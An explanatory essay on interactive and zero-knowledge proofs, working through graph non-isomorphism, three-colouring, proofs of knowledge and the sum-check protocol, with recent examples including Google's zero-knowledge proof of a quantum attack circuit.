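# Interactive and probabilistically checkable proofs: being convinced without understanding

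## What it takes to be convinced by a prover you cannot follow

In an interactive proof, one party, the verifier, comes to accept a mathematical claim by asking another party, the prover, random questions and checking the answers. The prover may have vastly more computing power than the verifier, and the verifier has no reason to trust it. Interactive proofs belong to computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. The subject dates from 1985, and within about a decade theorists had come to accept as proofs both conversations and long texts that the reader checks in only a few random places. Either kind of proof can leave a weak verifier almost certain that the claim is true without understanding why.

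Judging claims from a prover you cannot follow has recently become a practical problem. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the more theoretical ones on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, includes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Anyone who wants to rely on such results without following them needs to know how far checking alone can go. The theory of interactive proofs answers this exactly for certain claims, as an example with two very small graphs shows.

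### Two graphs and a hidden coin

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one can turn it into the other. Suppose one graph is a ring of six vertices, called a six-cycle, and another is two separate triangles. Both have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has exactly two neighbours, but the graphs are not isomorphic because relabelling cannot break a ring into two pieces.

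Anyone can see that with six vertices, but with several thousand and no obvious pieces, a verifier might have to take somebody's word for it. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave a way to avoid this in *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991). Their method works as follows on the small example.

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret. Heads means the ring, tails the two triangles.
2. It shuffles the labels 1 to 6 at random, with all 720 orders equally likely, and sends the prover the resulting list of edges.
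3. The prover names the graph from which the verifier started.
4. The verifier compares the answer with its coin.

If the claim is true, a capable prover always answers correctly. The 720 shuffles turn the ring into 60 different edge lists and the triangles into 10, and no list comes from both graphs. A prover with enough time can try every relabelling until one of the two graphs matches the list it was given.

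Now suppose the claim is false, so that the verifier unknowingly holds the same graph twice, under different labels. Write the second graph as $G_1 = \sigma(G_0)$, where $\sigma$ is the relabelling. A uniformly random shuffle $\pi$ turns $G_1$ into $\pi\sigma(G_0)$, and $\pi\sigma$ is also uniformly random. Every edge list is therefore as likely after heads as after tails, so the list that reaches the prover carries no information about the coin. Any strategy the prover uses will guess the coin correctly half the time, however intelligent the prover is and however much computing power it has.

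So the verifier repeats the test, with a new coin flip and a new shuffle each time. If the graphs were the same, the chance of twenty right answers in a row would be $2^{-20}$, or one in 1,048,576. For forty rounds, it would be about one in a trillion.

That figure is the chance that a false claim survives the test. The chance that the claim is false after the test also depends on what the verifier believed beforehand. After twenty right answers, a verifier who began 99.9 per cent sure that the graphs were the same should still think there is about one chance in a thousand that they are. Twenty more right answers cut this to roughly one in a billion, so a verifier who starts out very doubtful needs only some extra rounds to be convinced.

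The verifier now knows that the graphs differ, but not in what feature, such as their triangles or the number of pieces. Each answer it received was the result of a coin toss it had already seen, so it could have written out the whole exchange alone. For a verifier that follows the rules, this is the property called zero knowledge.

The protocol works only if the coin stays secret, because a prover who could see it would answer correctly every time, whether or not the graphs differed. A biased coin also helps a cheat. If it comes up heads 60 per cent of the time, a prover who always answers "ring" has about a one in 27,000 chance of surviving twenty rounds. A shuffle that moves only a few labels is worse, since the list still looks like the graph it came from. The verifier therefore has to be sure of its own randomness, though it need not assume anything about the prover's honesty or limits.

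### The definitions

The general model has the same parts. The *prover* is powerful and tries to convince the verifier of a claim. It may be a person, a program or a team of either, and it may lie. The *verifier* is weak but honest. It must ask its questions, check the answers and decide whether to accept, all in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the input.

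*Completeness* is the requirement that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. The graph protocol achieves this with certainty, though the general definition allows a small chance of failure. The *soundness error* is the largest chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. It is 1/2 for one round of the graph protocol and $2^{-k}$ for $k$ rounds. Textbook definitions often require only that the verifier accept true claims at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most one third, because repeating the protocol and taking a majority vote can then make both errors arbitrarily small.

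One wrong answer makes the verifier reject, but a rejection doesn't prove that the two graphs are the same. The prover may have been careless, or too weak to tell them apart.

"Whatever the prover does" is meant literally, because the calculation assumes no limit on what the prover can compute. Beliefs about what is hard to compute sometimes turn out to be false. Many results in complexity theory assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for $n$ yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of short conditions. Under the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that needs only $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, where the $O$ hides a constant factor. The announcement included a proof in Lean, software that checks every step of a formally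 written argument. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes the consequences. Hardness results that had assumed the hypothesis lost that support within a week, though some of them may still be true. The refutation would have given no reason for doubt to a verifier who had accepted two graphs as different after twenty rounds.

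### Claims with a certificate and claims without

If the prover had claimed that two graphs were the *same*, the verifier would not have needed coins. The prover could have handed over the relabelling, and the verifier could have checked it edge by edge. Such a relabelling is a *certificate*, a fixed piece of data that anyone can check quickly to confirm a claim. Checking it requires no randomness or secrets and carries no probability of error, and someone who never interacted with the prover can do it later.

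NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the certificate may be much harder than checking it. Fortnow's Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem that is easy to check is also easy to solve, and it was still open when Fortnow wrote the post on 3 December 2026.

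PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, because a machine can try one certificate after another, reusing the same memory. It also contains questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game on a large board. A "yes" to that question seems to have no short certificate, because a winning strategy must include a reply to every line of play the opponent might choose.

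The claim "these two graphs differ" is hard to place among these classes. For the ring and the triangles, the prover can easily certify it by pointing at a triangle and letting the verifier confirm that the ring has none. For graphs in general, nobody has found a certificate that is always short. *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* therefore presents the protocol's existence as interesting in itself, because nobody had an efficient way to prove the claim before. Interactive proofs turned out to exist for far more than this one graph problem, namely for every problem in PSPACE and no others.

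The drawback is that only the verifier who tossed the coins is convinced. A certificate contains its own evidence, but the evidence in the graph protocol depends on the verifier knowing that the prover could not have seen the coin, which a list of questions and right answers doesn't show.

### Private coins and public coins

Two papers at the same conference in 1985 independently introduced the model. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed probabilistic proofs, in which the verifier might be wrongly convinced of a statement $n$ bits long with a very small probability, say $1/2^n$. They wrote that to check such a proof efficiently, the verifier "must actively ask questions". Their verifier kept its coin tosses hidden from the prover. In László Babai's *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*, the verifier is called Arthur and the prover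 Merlin, and Merlin can see Arthur's coin tosses.

The graph protocol followed a year later; Goldreich (2003) dates its first appearance to a conference in 1986. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed, also in 1986, that a public-coin protocol with two more rounds can replace any private-coin one, so Arthur can handle the graph problem too, although it seems beyond him. Babai and Shlomo Moran's *Arthur-Merlin games* (1988) then gave a direct proof for the graph problem.

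The usual public-coin version works by counting. It pairs every edge list that either graph can produce with each of that list's symmetries, the relabellings that leave it unchanged. The ring gives 60 lists with 12 symmetries each, and the triangles give 10 lists with 72 each, so each graph contributes 720 pairs, for a total of 1,440. If the graphs were isomorphic, the two collections would coincide and the total would be only 720. Proving that the graphs differ therefore reduces to proving that the combined collection has the larger size.

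To test the size, the verifier publicly picks a random hash function, which scatters items over a fixed range of values, and a random target value. The prover has to produce a member of the collection that lands on the target, together with the relabelling that shows it is a member. Even an honest prover will sometimes have nothing to show, but a larger collection hits the target noticeably more often, so the verifier can tell the two sizes apart by counting successes over enough trials. Seeing the coins doesn't help a cheating prover, because it can't produce a member that lands on the target if none exists. The need for secrecy therefore comes from the particular protocol, not from the claim.

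### Conviction and understanding

The verifier finishes the graph protocol with *conviction*, which is justified confidence that a claim is true. *Understanding* means grasping why the claim is true well enough to explain, adapt or extend it.

Someone who has noticed that the ring is in one piece and the triangles are in two can tell at once that a seven-cycle also differs from a graph made of a triangle and a square. But the verifier that has only run the protocol must run it again with the prover for the new pair.

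Whether a verifier needs to know how two graphs differ depends on what the verifier wants to do. Chemists, for example, draw molecules as graphs. A chemist checking whether a compound is already in a database needs only a yes or no, but one who has compared two compounds and wants to design a third with the useful property of the second needs to find out how they differ.

Most proofs hand over some of both. The journal version by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) opens with this point. To prove that a graph has a tour that visits every vertex once and returns to the start, it is enough to exhibit the tour, but the tour tells the reader a good deal more than the single bit "yes, there is one". Their theory set out to measure that surplus, and their zero-knowledge proofs are those in which it is nil. (Surplus knowledge in their sense isn't yet understanding, of course. One can hold a valid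 tour through a thousand vertices and have no idea why the graph allows one.)

Fortnow's experience suggests that a verifier might still lack understanding even if it saw a whole proof and checked every step. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls starting graduate school in 1985, when his advisor, Sipser, gave him a handwritten manuscript of Johan Håstad's switching lemma, a result about how simple logical circuits collapse when one fixes some of their inputs at random. After many hours he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the proof, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing", Fortnow writes. He really understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

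Reading the whole proof had convinced him without giving him understanding. But the same post also describes how working through early versions of two other theorems forced him to understand them well enough to explain them to others. Checking a written proof can therefore produce understanding, though nobody can count on it. The graph protocol cannot, because there are no proof steps to work through.

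Fortnow mentions a third situation, probably the most common. He gave up on fully understanding some famous results, and for those he says he has to trust the authors and others who he hopes have read the paper. This confidence rests on testimony. It may be reasonable, but nobody can assign it a soundness error.

### How hard it is to compare two graphs

The graph protocol is useful only if the verifier can't easily compare the graphs alone. Trying every relabelling takes up to $n!$ attempts for $n$ vertices, a number with 158 digits when $n = 100$. The verifier can settle many pairs quickly by counting each vertex's neighbours, then sorting the vertices by the kinds of neighbour they have, and repeating the sort with the new groups. This method can't distinguish the ring from the triangles, because every vertex in both graphs has two neighbours, each of which also has two neighbours, so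 the vertices all stay in one group.

For three decades the best general bound for graph isomorphism was $\exp(O(\sqrt{n \log n}))$ steps, due to Eugene Luks in 1983. Babai, who had introduced Arthur and Merlin, lowered it to $\exp((\log n)^{O(1)})$ in *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time* (2015). He combined Luks's way of handling whole families of relabellings at once with small local tests for hidden symmetry. The new bound is close to polynomial but not polynomial. Scott Aaronson, in Quanta Magazine (2015), placed the problem in "the greater metropolitan area" of P, the class of problems computers can solve efficiently.

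On 4 January 2017, about fourteen months after researchers had hailed the result as the advance of the decade, Babai retracted the claim because Harald Helfgott had found an error. Babai announced a repair five days later, and Helfgott confirmed it within the week, according to Quanta Magazine's *Graph Isomorphism Vanquished — Again* (2017). Still, experts had been confident for over a year in an argument that did not work as written, and no one could have said in advance how likely such a failure was.

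The best current bound is $\exp(O((\log n)^2))$ steps, which Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (November 2026) proved in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*. The corrected version of Babai's algorithm had an explicit bound of $\exp(O((\log n)^3))$. The new algorithm saves steps by carrying a record of the symmetry already removed into every smaller problem it creates, so it never has to remove the same symmetry twice. To compare the bounds as powers of 2, set the hidden constants to one, use logarithms to base 2, and take a graph with about a billion vertices. The exponent is roughly 179,000 for Luks's bound, 27,000 for the corrected Babai bound and 900 for the new one. An algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps would have an exponent of 90. An earlier preprint by another author had already stated the $n^{O(\log n)}$ bound, but Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz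 give an infinite family of graphs on which one of its tests fails.

The protocol itself supplies some of the best evidence that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete. The NP-complete problems, such as 3-SAT, are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, the public-coin proof that two graphs differ would yield similar proofs for the "no" answers to every question in NP. *Arthur-Merlin games* credits Boppana, Håstad and Zachos with showing that the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on top of NP, would then collapse to its second level. Most theorists expect that it does not collapse.

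Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that works for all graphs. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists none among the October 2026 results; its nearest entry concerns the complexity of Weisfeiler–Leman refinement, the general form of the neighbour-sorting method. If such an algorithm is found, the verifier can compare the graphs without the prover. It will then rely on the proof that the algorithm is correct. Such proofs can be hard even for specialists to follow, and Fortnow's comment on Babai's proof in Computational Complexity begins "Don't even get me started".

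## A graph colouring proved without being shown

The prover in the graph protocol had no certificate to hide, and the verifier already knew each answer it received. Often, though, a prover has a certificate and wants to keep it secret, perhaps because it is a password or a method of attack. The prover must then convince the verifier that the certificate exists without revealing anything else. Goldreich and colleagues found a way to do this for every claim in NP, using a protocol for a single problem, graph colouring.

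A three-colouring of a graph gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Not every graph has one. For example, four vertices with an edge between every pair need four colours. Checking a proposed colouring requires looking at each edge once, but deciding whether a graph has a three-colouring is NP-complete.

### One edge at a time

The protocol is easiest to follow if we imagine physical boxes, each with its own lock and key. Both parties have the graph, but only the prover has a colouring.

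1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, with all six arrangements equally likely. All the red vertices might become blue, for example, and all the blue ones green.
2. It puts each vertex's new colour in a box marked with that vertex's number, locks the boxes and hands them over without the keys.
3. The verifier picks an edge at random.
4. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
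5. The verifier opens them and rejects unless it finds two different colours.

The next round starts with a new arrangement and new boxes.

If the graph has no three-colouring, at least one edge fails the check however the prover fills the boxes. With $m$ edges, the verifier finds a bad one with probability at least $1/m$ in each round. On a graph of 100 edges, a cheating prover therefore survives a round with probability at most 0.99, and survives 2,000 rounds with probability at most $0.99^{2000}$, or about two in a billion. The graph protocol reaches the same bound in 29 rounds. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe $m^2$ rounds, which brings the error below $e^{-m}$.

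The prover has to fill the boxes before it learns which edge the verifier wants. If it could change a colour afterwards, it would pass every time. A message that fixes a value without revealing it is called a *commitment*.

Rearranging the colours at random before each round keeps the prover's colouring secret. Over 2,000 rounds the verifier opens each of the 100 edges about twenty times, and could work out the whole colouring if the colours stayed the same. With the colours rearranged, an opened edge is equally likely to show any of the six ordered pairs of different colours, whichever valid colouring the prover has.

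The digital version replaces the boxes with encryption. The prover feeds each colour, together with a string of random bits, into a public function and sends the result. To open a box, the prover reveals the colour and the bits, and the verifier recomputes the function. Two different colours never give the same result, so even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot change a colour it has committed to, and the soundness calculation is unchanged.

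The secrecy is weaker than the assurance that a colouring exists. Because each encrypted result fits only one colour, a verifier with unlimited time could try every string of bits and read the entire colouring. Keeping it hidden requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would show that P and NP differ. If someone breaks the encryption twenty years from now, anybody who kept the messages can extract the colouring, but the verifier will still have equally good reason to believe that it exists.

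### The simulator

After 2,000 rounds, the verifier has seen 4,000 colours and many locked boxes. To show that these reveal nothing about how the graph is coloured, Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether the verifier could have produced them all without the prover.

Their definition concerns the transcript, a written record of everything said and of the verifier's own coin tosses. A proof has zero knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, there is a simulator, an efficient program that never contacts the prover but, for any true claim, writes transcripts that no efficient test can tell from real ones. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine the test as a judge who receives a transcript and answers 0 or 1. Real and simulated transcripts are indistinguishable if every such judge answers 1 with almost the same probability for both, meaning that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of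 $1/n$ as the length $n$ of the claim grows.

The coin tosses belong in the record because the verifier may learn something from messages that reveal nothing to an eavesdropper. Suppose the verifier secretly picks 2 and sends its square, 4. The prover replies with a random square root of 4 modulo 15, which could be 2, 7, 8 or 13. An eavesdropper who sees 4 and 7 could have produced that pair alone by picking 7 and squaring it modulo 15. But the verifier also knows that it picked 2, and the difference $7 - 2 = 5$ is a factor of 15. Half of the possible replies give a factor in this way, and the method works equally well for numbers too large to factor directly.

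"Every efficient verifier" includes verifiers that break the rules. In the simple graph protocol, a dishonest verifier could send a third graph instead of a shuffled copy and learn which of the two originals it matches. Goldreich and colleagues therefore say that protocol is "probably" not zero-knowledge. In their repaired version, the verifier must first show that it knows a relabelling that links its graph to one of the two originals.

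A dishonest verifier in the colouring protocol might use the encrypted colours to choose its edge, so the simulator runs the verifier's program and tries to guess which edge it will choose.

1. It chooses the random bits that the verifier's program will use, and keeps them fixed throughout.
2. It picks a random edge and two different random colours for its ends.
3. It commits to those two colours, and to a meaningless 0 at every other vertex.
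4. It gives the commitments to the verifier's program and sees which edge the program asks for.
5. If the guess was right, it opens the two commitments and adds the round to the transcript. If not, it deletes the attempt, resets the verifier's program to the start of the round and goes back to step 2.

The verifier's program can't distinguish encrypted zeros from encrypted colours, so the guess is right about once in $m$ attempts. For 100 edges, the simulator needs roughly 100 attempts per round, or 200,000 for the whole transcript. If the program behaved noticeably differently when given zeros, someone could use it to break the encryption, contradicting the assumption that the encryption is secure. A similar argument shows that no efficient test can distinguish the finished forgery from a real transcript.

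It may seem odd that a program with no colouring can produce a convincing record while a cheating prover gets caught. The difference is that the simulator can erase its failures, which a verifier in a live conversation would never permit. (Someone who only receives the transcript cannot know whether anybody erased anything, and so has no reason to be convinced by it.)

If the claim is true, talking to the prover does not enable the verifier to efficiently compute anything it could not compute before, such as part of a colouring or the factors of some unrelated number. The verifier could instead run the simulator and apply the same computation to the forged transcript as it would have applied to the real one. If this worked noticeably less often, the computation would be an efficient test for forgeries, and there is no such test.

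"Efficiently" allows the simulation to take longer than the real conversation. Goldreich and colleagues call the ratio of the two times *knowledge tightness*. For this protocol the ratio is about $m$, so the definition would still allow a conversation to speed up some task for the verifier by a factor of 100. Other protocols bring the ratio down to a constant. The rounds also have to run one after another. If the prover sent the boxes for all 2,000 rounds at once, the simulator would have to guess 2,000 edges together, with a $100^{-2000}$ chance of success. This proof that the protocol leaks nothing would then fail, although the faster version might still leak nothing.

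### How far the method reaches

Because three-colouring is NP-complete, the same protocol works for every claim in NP. Standard translations turn any such claim into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the claim is true. They also turn a certificate for the claim into a colouring, so a prover who has a certificate needs only ordinary computing power.

The method also applies to mathematical theorems, because "this theorem has a proof of at most a million symbols in a given logical system" is an NP claim. Blum's *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (1986) described how a mathematician could use this to convince a colleague that a theorem is true without giving "a single additional bit of information" about the proof.

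In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues extended the result to every claim that has an interactive proof, which means everything in PSPACE. Their proof, in *Everything provable is provable in zero-knowledge*, relies on the same assumption of secure encryption. The result cannot be extended further, because a zero-knowledge interactive proof is still an interactive proof.

The assumption about encryption is hard to remove. Goldreich and colleagues do without it for graph isomorphism and non-isomorphism, where their simulators reproduce the real conversation exactly. But a proof with secrecy that strong for an NP-complete problem would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau got around this by weakening soundness. Their protocols have perfect secrecy, but a prover with enough computing power could cheat, so they are called *arguments* rather than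 proofs. Another way to get around it is to question two provers who cannot talk to each other. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) showed that every NP claim then has a perfect zero-knowledge proof, with no assumption about what is hard to compute.

### No knowledge and no understanding

Knowledge in this theory is the ability to compute something. Understanding why a graph has a three-colouring would normally enable someone to colour it, or to colour a slightly altered graph. If the verifier could gain that ability from the conversation, it could also gain it from the simulator. Zero knowledge therefore guarantees that the verifier gains no insight that would let it do something new.

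The definition treats everything a verifier could work out in polynomial time as already known. It is fair to object to this use of the word "knowledge", because people often learn from being shown things they could have worked out. But the simulator produces an equally good transcript without having a colouring, so a reader who studies the transcript may learn about encryption but won't learn why this graph can be coloured.

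A protocol that leaks information may teach the verifier just as little as one that leaks nothing. The dishonest verifier with its third graph learns a fact it might never have computed, but has no better idea why the original two graphs differ. Even a prover who hands over the colouring may explain no more than the tour through a thousand vertices did. If someone adds an edge between two vertices of the same colour, the verifier may not know whether three colours are still enough.

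The verifier also learns that the claim is true, which the theory deliberately doesn't count as a leak. Goldreich and colleagues compare the verifier after the conversation with one "just told by a trusted oracle" that the claim is true. Anything the verifier can work out from that fact doesn't count as a leak either, though it can be very valuable to a researcher.

Google's work on quantum attacks is a recent example. Many cryptocurrencies depend on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. The resources needed for the attack depend mostly on the circuit that adds two points on the curve. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the expensive operations, would be enough. The best earlier estimate was about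 200 million gates and twice as many qubits. They kept the circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. Announcing the figures without proof would have been worse because, as Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* points out, unsubstantiated estimates can themselves damage confidence in a currency.

Two months later André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, published circuits of his own. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, reports about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. Craig Gidney, who had found the original improvement, was not surprised. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, explains that the most expensive step is a multiplication, and that the team had described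 a way to do it with fewer qubits in a paper on a different algorithm four months before the announcement. Schrottenloher adds that the announcement itself set out the overall design. (Manon Bischoff's account in Scientific American has the secret lasting "only a few days", but Gidney dates the first match to two months.)

None of this suggests that the zero-knowledge proof leaked. The definition covers only what the prover says during the proof, not what the prover published earlier. Gidney also thinks that "just knowing a solution exists" is sometimes enough. He cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Knowing that a solution exists doesn't speed up a program that was going to search anyway, but it can help people decide which problems deserve their time. Schrottenloher also had a target, the earlier papers and the outline of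 the design, so we can't tell from his success how much this knowledge alone helped, though it probably helped somewhat.

Bischoff complains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that nobody else can use a method they cannot see. Defenders got a number to plan with, but anyone who wanted to improve the circuit had to reinvent it first.

### Proving that one has a certificate

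The claim in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* begins "we possess a classical reversible circuit of a specified size". This is stronger than claiming that such a circuit exists. A protocol that establishes this stronger kind of claim is called a *proof of knowledge*.

A program is usually said to know a certificate if an efficient procedure that can reset the program and question it again can extract the certificate from it. In the colouring protocol, the procedure lets the prover lock its boxes, then asks for the first edge. It resets the prover to the moment after it locked the boxes and asks for the second edge, and so on through all 100. If every answer passes, the colours together make a complete three-colouring. A prover whose boxes never hold one has at most a two-in-a-billion chance of passing 2,000 rounds. The verifier can therefore conclude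 that a colouring exists and that the prover knows one, although it can't extract the colouring because it can't reset the prover.

The protocol for two different graphs proves only that the claim is true, since its prover need not hold a certificate. In other cases the claim is trivially true, and the prover must show that they hold the certificate. Every valid public key has a matching secret key, so a bank learns nothing from a proof that a customer's secret key exists. It needs to know that the person asking for access holds that key. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir built an identification scheme on this idea in the 1980s.

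Google's proof shows that a checking program accepted a secret circuit. The program tests the circuit on nine thousand random inputs. A circuit that was wrong on one input in a hundred would pass with probability about $5 \times 10^{-40}$, but one that was wrong on one in a hundred thousand would usually pass. Google therefore claims only that the circuit is right on "most inputs", which is enough for the quantum attack.

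These figures depend on the program working as intended, and at first it didn't. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited several bugs in Google's code to produce its own proof, with better figures than Google's on every measure but no advance in quantum computing behind them. According to Bischoff, the flawed version could even "prove" that the attack needed no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But for about two weeks, a prover with no such circuit could also have produced a proof like the published one, and calculating the soundness error would not have revealed the problem.

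A proof of knowledge also makes public who has the secret. Blum's mathematician would want that, since it establishes who had the proof first. Gidney considers it a reason not to announce attacks this way, because anyone willing to use force then knows whom to threaten.

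## The number of solutions of a formula: the sum-check protocol

The colouring protocol needs a prover who holds a certificate, but many claims about counts have no known short certificate. Suppose a prover says that a logical formula has exactly four solutions. The prover can list four, and the verifier can check each of them, but the list doesn't rule out a fifth. With 300 yes-or-no variables, there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ assignments to consider, more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the visible universe.

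The sum-check protocol can convince a verifier of exactly how many solutions a formula has. The formula is turned into a polynomial, and the verifier tests the prover's claims about it at random points. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) introduced the technique for a related counting problem in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, and others soon adapted it to formulas.

### From a formula to a polynomial

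The formula ($x_1$ or $x_2$) and (not $x_1$ or $x_3$) has four solutions among its eight possible assignments. If $x_1$ is false, $x_2$ must be true and $x_3$ is free. If $x_1$ is true, $x_3$ must be true and $x_2$ is free.

Now write 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not $a$" becomes $1-a$, "$a$ and $b$" becomes $ab$, and "$a$ or $b$" becomes $a+b-ab$. The formula turns into

$$P(x_1,x_2,x_3) = (x_1+x_2-x_1x_2)(1-x_1+x_1x_3).$$

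$P$ equals 1 at each solution and 0 at every other assignment, so adding up its values at the eight assignments gives the number of solutions. The protocol also depends on the values of $P$ at points such as $(5, 11, 20)$, which are not truth assignments.

All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. A formula with three variables has at most eight solutions, so the remainder equals the count.

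### An honest count

The prover claims that the sum is 4, and the conversation then runs as follows.

1. The prover leaves the first variable open as $X$, adds up $P$ over the four settings of $x_2$ and $x_3$, and sends the result, $2+X-X^2$.
2. The verifier checks that the degree is at most 2, and that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. Both values are 2.
3. It picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and sends it to the prover. The polynomial's value there is $-18$, which is 83 modulo 101.
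4. The prover now has to show that $P(5,x_2,x_3)$, added up over the four settings of $x_2$ and $x_3$, gives 83. The two parties treat $x_2$ and then $x_3$ in the same way.

| Round | Claimed sum | Prover's polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $2+X-X^2$ | 2 and 2 | 5 | 83 |
| 2 | 83 | $86+12X$ | 86 and 98 | 11 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | $55+7X$ | 55 and 62 | 20 | 94 |

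After the third round no variables are left, and the claim is that $P(5,11,20) = 94$. The verifier checks this alone. The two brackets are $-39$ and $96$, their product is $-3{,}744$, and the remainder is 94, as claimed.

This last step is the only time the verifier calculates anything from the formula itself. It evaluates $P$ once instead of eight times. This saves little with three variables, but with 300 variables the verifier would still need only one evaluation.

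### A false count

Suppose the prover claims that there are five solutions. It can't send $2+X-X^2$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so it has to send a different polynomial of degree at most 2.

Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree in at most two points. Their difference is a polynomial of degree at most 2 that isn't zero everywhere, and each point $a$ where it vanishes allows us to divide it by $X-a$, which lowers the degree by one. After two such divisions only a nonzero constant remains. (The argument needs a prime such as 101. Modulo 8, the polynomial $X^2-1$ vanishes at 1, 3, 5 and 7.)

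One of the best false polynomials the prover can send is $41+24X$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 41 and 65, which add up to 106, or 5 modulo 101, so it passes the check. It agrees with the true polynomial only at 26 and 52. If the verifier picks either of these, the prover can answer truthfully from then on. If the verifier picks 5, the false polynomial gives 60 but the true one gives 83, so the prover must defend another false sum.

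In each of the next two rounds the true polynomial is a straight line, and a false line meets it in at most one point. A prover who never gets lucky ends up with a false claim about one value of $P$, which the verifier checks directly. The chance of escaping is therefore at most

$$\frac{2}{101}+\frac{1}{101}+\frac{1}{101} = \frac{4}{101},$$

or just under 4 per cent, however powerful the prover is.

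The formula's variables only take the values 0 and 1, but the verifier also picks numbers like 5 because a false polynomial of low degree is wrong at almost every point. If the verifier picked only 0 or 1 each time, the prover could split its false total of 5 into 2 and 3 so that one of them was true, and the verifier would follow the true one with probability 1/2. If the prover did this in every round, the verifier would catch the lie with probability 1/8 for three variables, and $2^{-300}$ for 300.

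The degree limit matters for the same reason. Without it, the prover could add $1-X^{100}$ to the true polynomial, which would raise the total from 4 to 5. The added term equals zero at every number from 1 to 100, so the verifier would notice the change only if it picked 0.

The order of the messages matters too. A prover who knew in advance that the verifier would pick 5 could send $25+57X-X^2$, which is consistent with the total of 5 and has the correct value, 83, at $X=5$. The prover must therefore send each polynomial before it learns the verifier's next number, but the numbers need not stay secret after that.

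### A larger field

The integers modulo a prime form a field, a number system that allows division by anything except zero. Four per cent is a poor guarantee, but a larger field improves it with little extra work. For formulas like this one, a list of conditions joined by "and", the numerator of the fraction is at most the number of times variables occur in the formula, which is four here. The denominator is the prime, and doubling its number of digits roughly squares it.

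For example, a formula with 300 variables and 1,200 conditions of three variables each has 3,600 occurrences of variables. The prime has to exceed $2^{300}$, since otherwise two possible counts could leave the same remainder. With the prime $2^{521}-1$, the verifier accepts a false count with probability below $10^{-152}$. The prover sends at most 3,900 coefficients, about 250 kilobytes in all.

The verifier is then convinced of a count that it could never have made by trying assignments. It also learns more than the count, since the protocol isn't zero-knowledge. In the small example, the values 2 and 2 show that half the solutions have $x_1$ false. But the verifier doesn't learn why the formula has that many solutions, and if someone adds one condition to the formula, it has to ask the prover again.

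### From counting to IP = PSPACE

The protocol can also prove that a formula has no solution, by proving that its number of solutions is zero. As Lyuu (2007) notes in lecture slides, nobody knows how to give a short certificate of this in general. Babai illustrates the problem with a fable in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990). King Arthur wants to seat 150 knights at the Round Table so that no neighbours fight. Merlin sees at once that no such seating exists but cannot convince the king, and he spends centuries locked in a cave until the new protocol arrives by e-mail.

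Until late 1989, most theorists believed that interactive proofs could verify little beyond NP. On 27 November, Noam Nisan told a few friends that he could verify a hard counting function by questioning several provers who could not talk to each other. Fortnow kept asking whether one prover would be enough. By 11 December the group in Chicago had a protocol that needed only one prover, and they announced it two days later.

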